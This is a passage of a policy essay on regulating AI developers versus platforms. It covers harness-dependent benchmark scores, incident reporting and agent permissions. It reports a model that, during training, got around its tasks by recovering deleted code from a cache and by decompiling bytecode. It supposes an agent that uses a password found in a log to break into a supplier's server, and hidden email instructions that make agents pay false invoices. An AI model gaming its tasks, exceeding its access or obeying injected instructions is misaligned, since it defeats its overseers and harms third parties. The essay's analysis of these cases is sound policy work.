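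The weights were the same, so the difference came from the software. If a law set its threshold at 80% on a test like this, Astra would fall below it in one harness and above it in the other. Comparisons between models also depend on the harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, itself included, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already claimed large gains for Sol from retaining its reasoning and compacting its conversations.

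This is weaker evidence about independent platforms than it may seem, because the developer designed the features that made the difference. The adapter may also remove a handicap more than it adds a skill. A person who could remember only a page of notes between turns would play worse too, and restoring their memory would improve their play without making them cleverer.

Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, has made a claim that bears more directly on outsiders. It reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 99.95% in its harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. The result would be striking if ARC Prize confirmed it under the same conditions, but for now it is a vendor's claim about its own product.

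None of these scores measures danger. ARC Prize says the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and closed-ended goals. Better memory would probably help a model carry out a long computer intrusion, where it has to keep track of passwords and failed attempts, but measuring how much would require running the same two harnesses on hacking tasks. The result might be different for biology, since remembering its own reasoning doesn't give a model facts about pathogens that it never learned.

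Danger also depends on which systems the model can access. In another test, ARC Prize gave Astra a sandbox, an isolated space for running code, and Astra wrote its own maze solvers and planning programs. ARC Prize attributes the results to the model and its tools together, and saw no sign that Astra tried to leave the sandbox. The same abilities would be much more dangerous if the model had access to a hospital's servers.

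### Developer or platform

Supporters of keeping the duties on developers argue that only the developer can retrain a model, test it before anyone uses it, and see how it behaves across thousands of products. If a model gives accurate advice on nerve agents, Quillby can filter some of the answers but can't remove the knowledge from the model. Covering platforms would also multiply the number of regulated companies, most of which would have nothing to add to the developer's own risk assessment.

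Developers also have some control over platforms through contracts. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, with a proposed end date of 12 November. According to Shah and Kalia's report for Reuters, OpenAI said that it usually relies on custom contracts with large partners, partly so that "the integration provides for safety at scale". A developer could use such a contract to require spending limits or human approval.

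The episode also shows the limits of that control. OpenAI acted because it did not trust Elon Musk's companies to respect its terms, not because an agent had caused harm. It gave 76 days' notice and extended Cursor's access on the last day. A developer that has published its weights has much less leverage, because a platform can keep running its own copy.

The opposing view is that whoever grants the tools and permissions controls much of the risk. Brundage and colleagues support part of this view, arguing that risk comes from the interaction of digital systems, hardware and governance rather than from models alone, and that a change in the surrounding software can make an old assessment misleading. However, they were writing about audits of frontier companies, and applying their argument to a company like Fennick requires a further inference.

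Platforms that train on open weights, and not only the original developer, can test and alter a model. While Cursor was training Composer 2.5 from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, the model found ways around its tasks. In one case, it worked out the file format of a leftover cache to recover a function that Cursor had deleted. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode, the compiled form of a program, to reconstruct a missing interface. Moonshot could not have found this behavior by testing Kimi K2.5, because it appeared during Cursor's own training, on tasks that Cursor wrote.

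For the others, the better answer depends on the harm. The developer has most of the control over dangerous information a model can provide, but the platform often has more control over what an agent does with a customer's password, because the platform decided to let the agent use it.

### Three middle courses

A legislature could require platforms to report serious incidents to the model's developer. Suppose one of Brackwell's agents, while repairing a program, finds a supplier's password in a log file and uses it to enter the supplier's server. Brackwell has a record of every command, but the developer may have only one stream of text among millions, and its deadline for reporting doesn't start until it discovers the incident. A duty to tell the developer within 72 hours would be a small burden on Brackwell and could help the developer correct the model for everyone who uses it.

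A break-in that injured nobody would probably not be a "critical safety incident" under SB 53, so the legislature would need a wider definition for these reports. If the agent had been running on Composer 2.5, the original developer would be Moonshot, which could do nothing about Cursor's version. The platform should therefore also report to a regulator. The Kill Switch Act would require covered entities to do so within 15 days.

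The law could also cover a platform only if it does substantial further training. A minimum of 10^25 operations for that training would cover Cursor, which used about three times as many on Composer 2.5. This seems right, since nobody else could test the finished model. But Cursor could run thousands of sub-agents on an Anthropic model in Projects without training anything. The rule would not apply to that product, so it would close a gap in the law on models without regulating the permissions agents are given.

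A lighter tier could address permissions directly. It might apply to large platforms whose agents act on outside systems without a person's approval. These platforms would have to publish their default permissions, keep logs, test new permissions before granting them widely, and be able to suspend every agent at once. Suppose criminals send Fennick's customers emails with hidden instructions, and the agent pays a false invoice of $200 for each of 40,000 people. The developer could have trained the model to resist such instructions better, but Fennick chose to allow payments of that size without approval, and only Fennick can stop all of its agents right away. The total loss is $8 million, far below the $100 million threshold in the Kill Switch Act's definition of an incident.

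The boundary of a lighter tier is hard to draw. Accounting software with a button that lets an AI pay invoices would meet the description just as Fennick does, and a bank's chatbot might too. A revenue threshold would exempt small companies but not a large bank. A platform could also avoid the tier by asking users to approve every action, though many users would soon approve actions without reading them.
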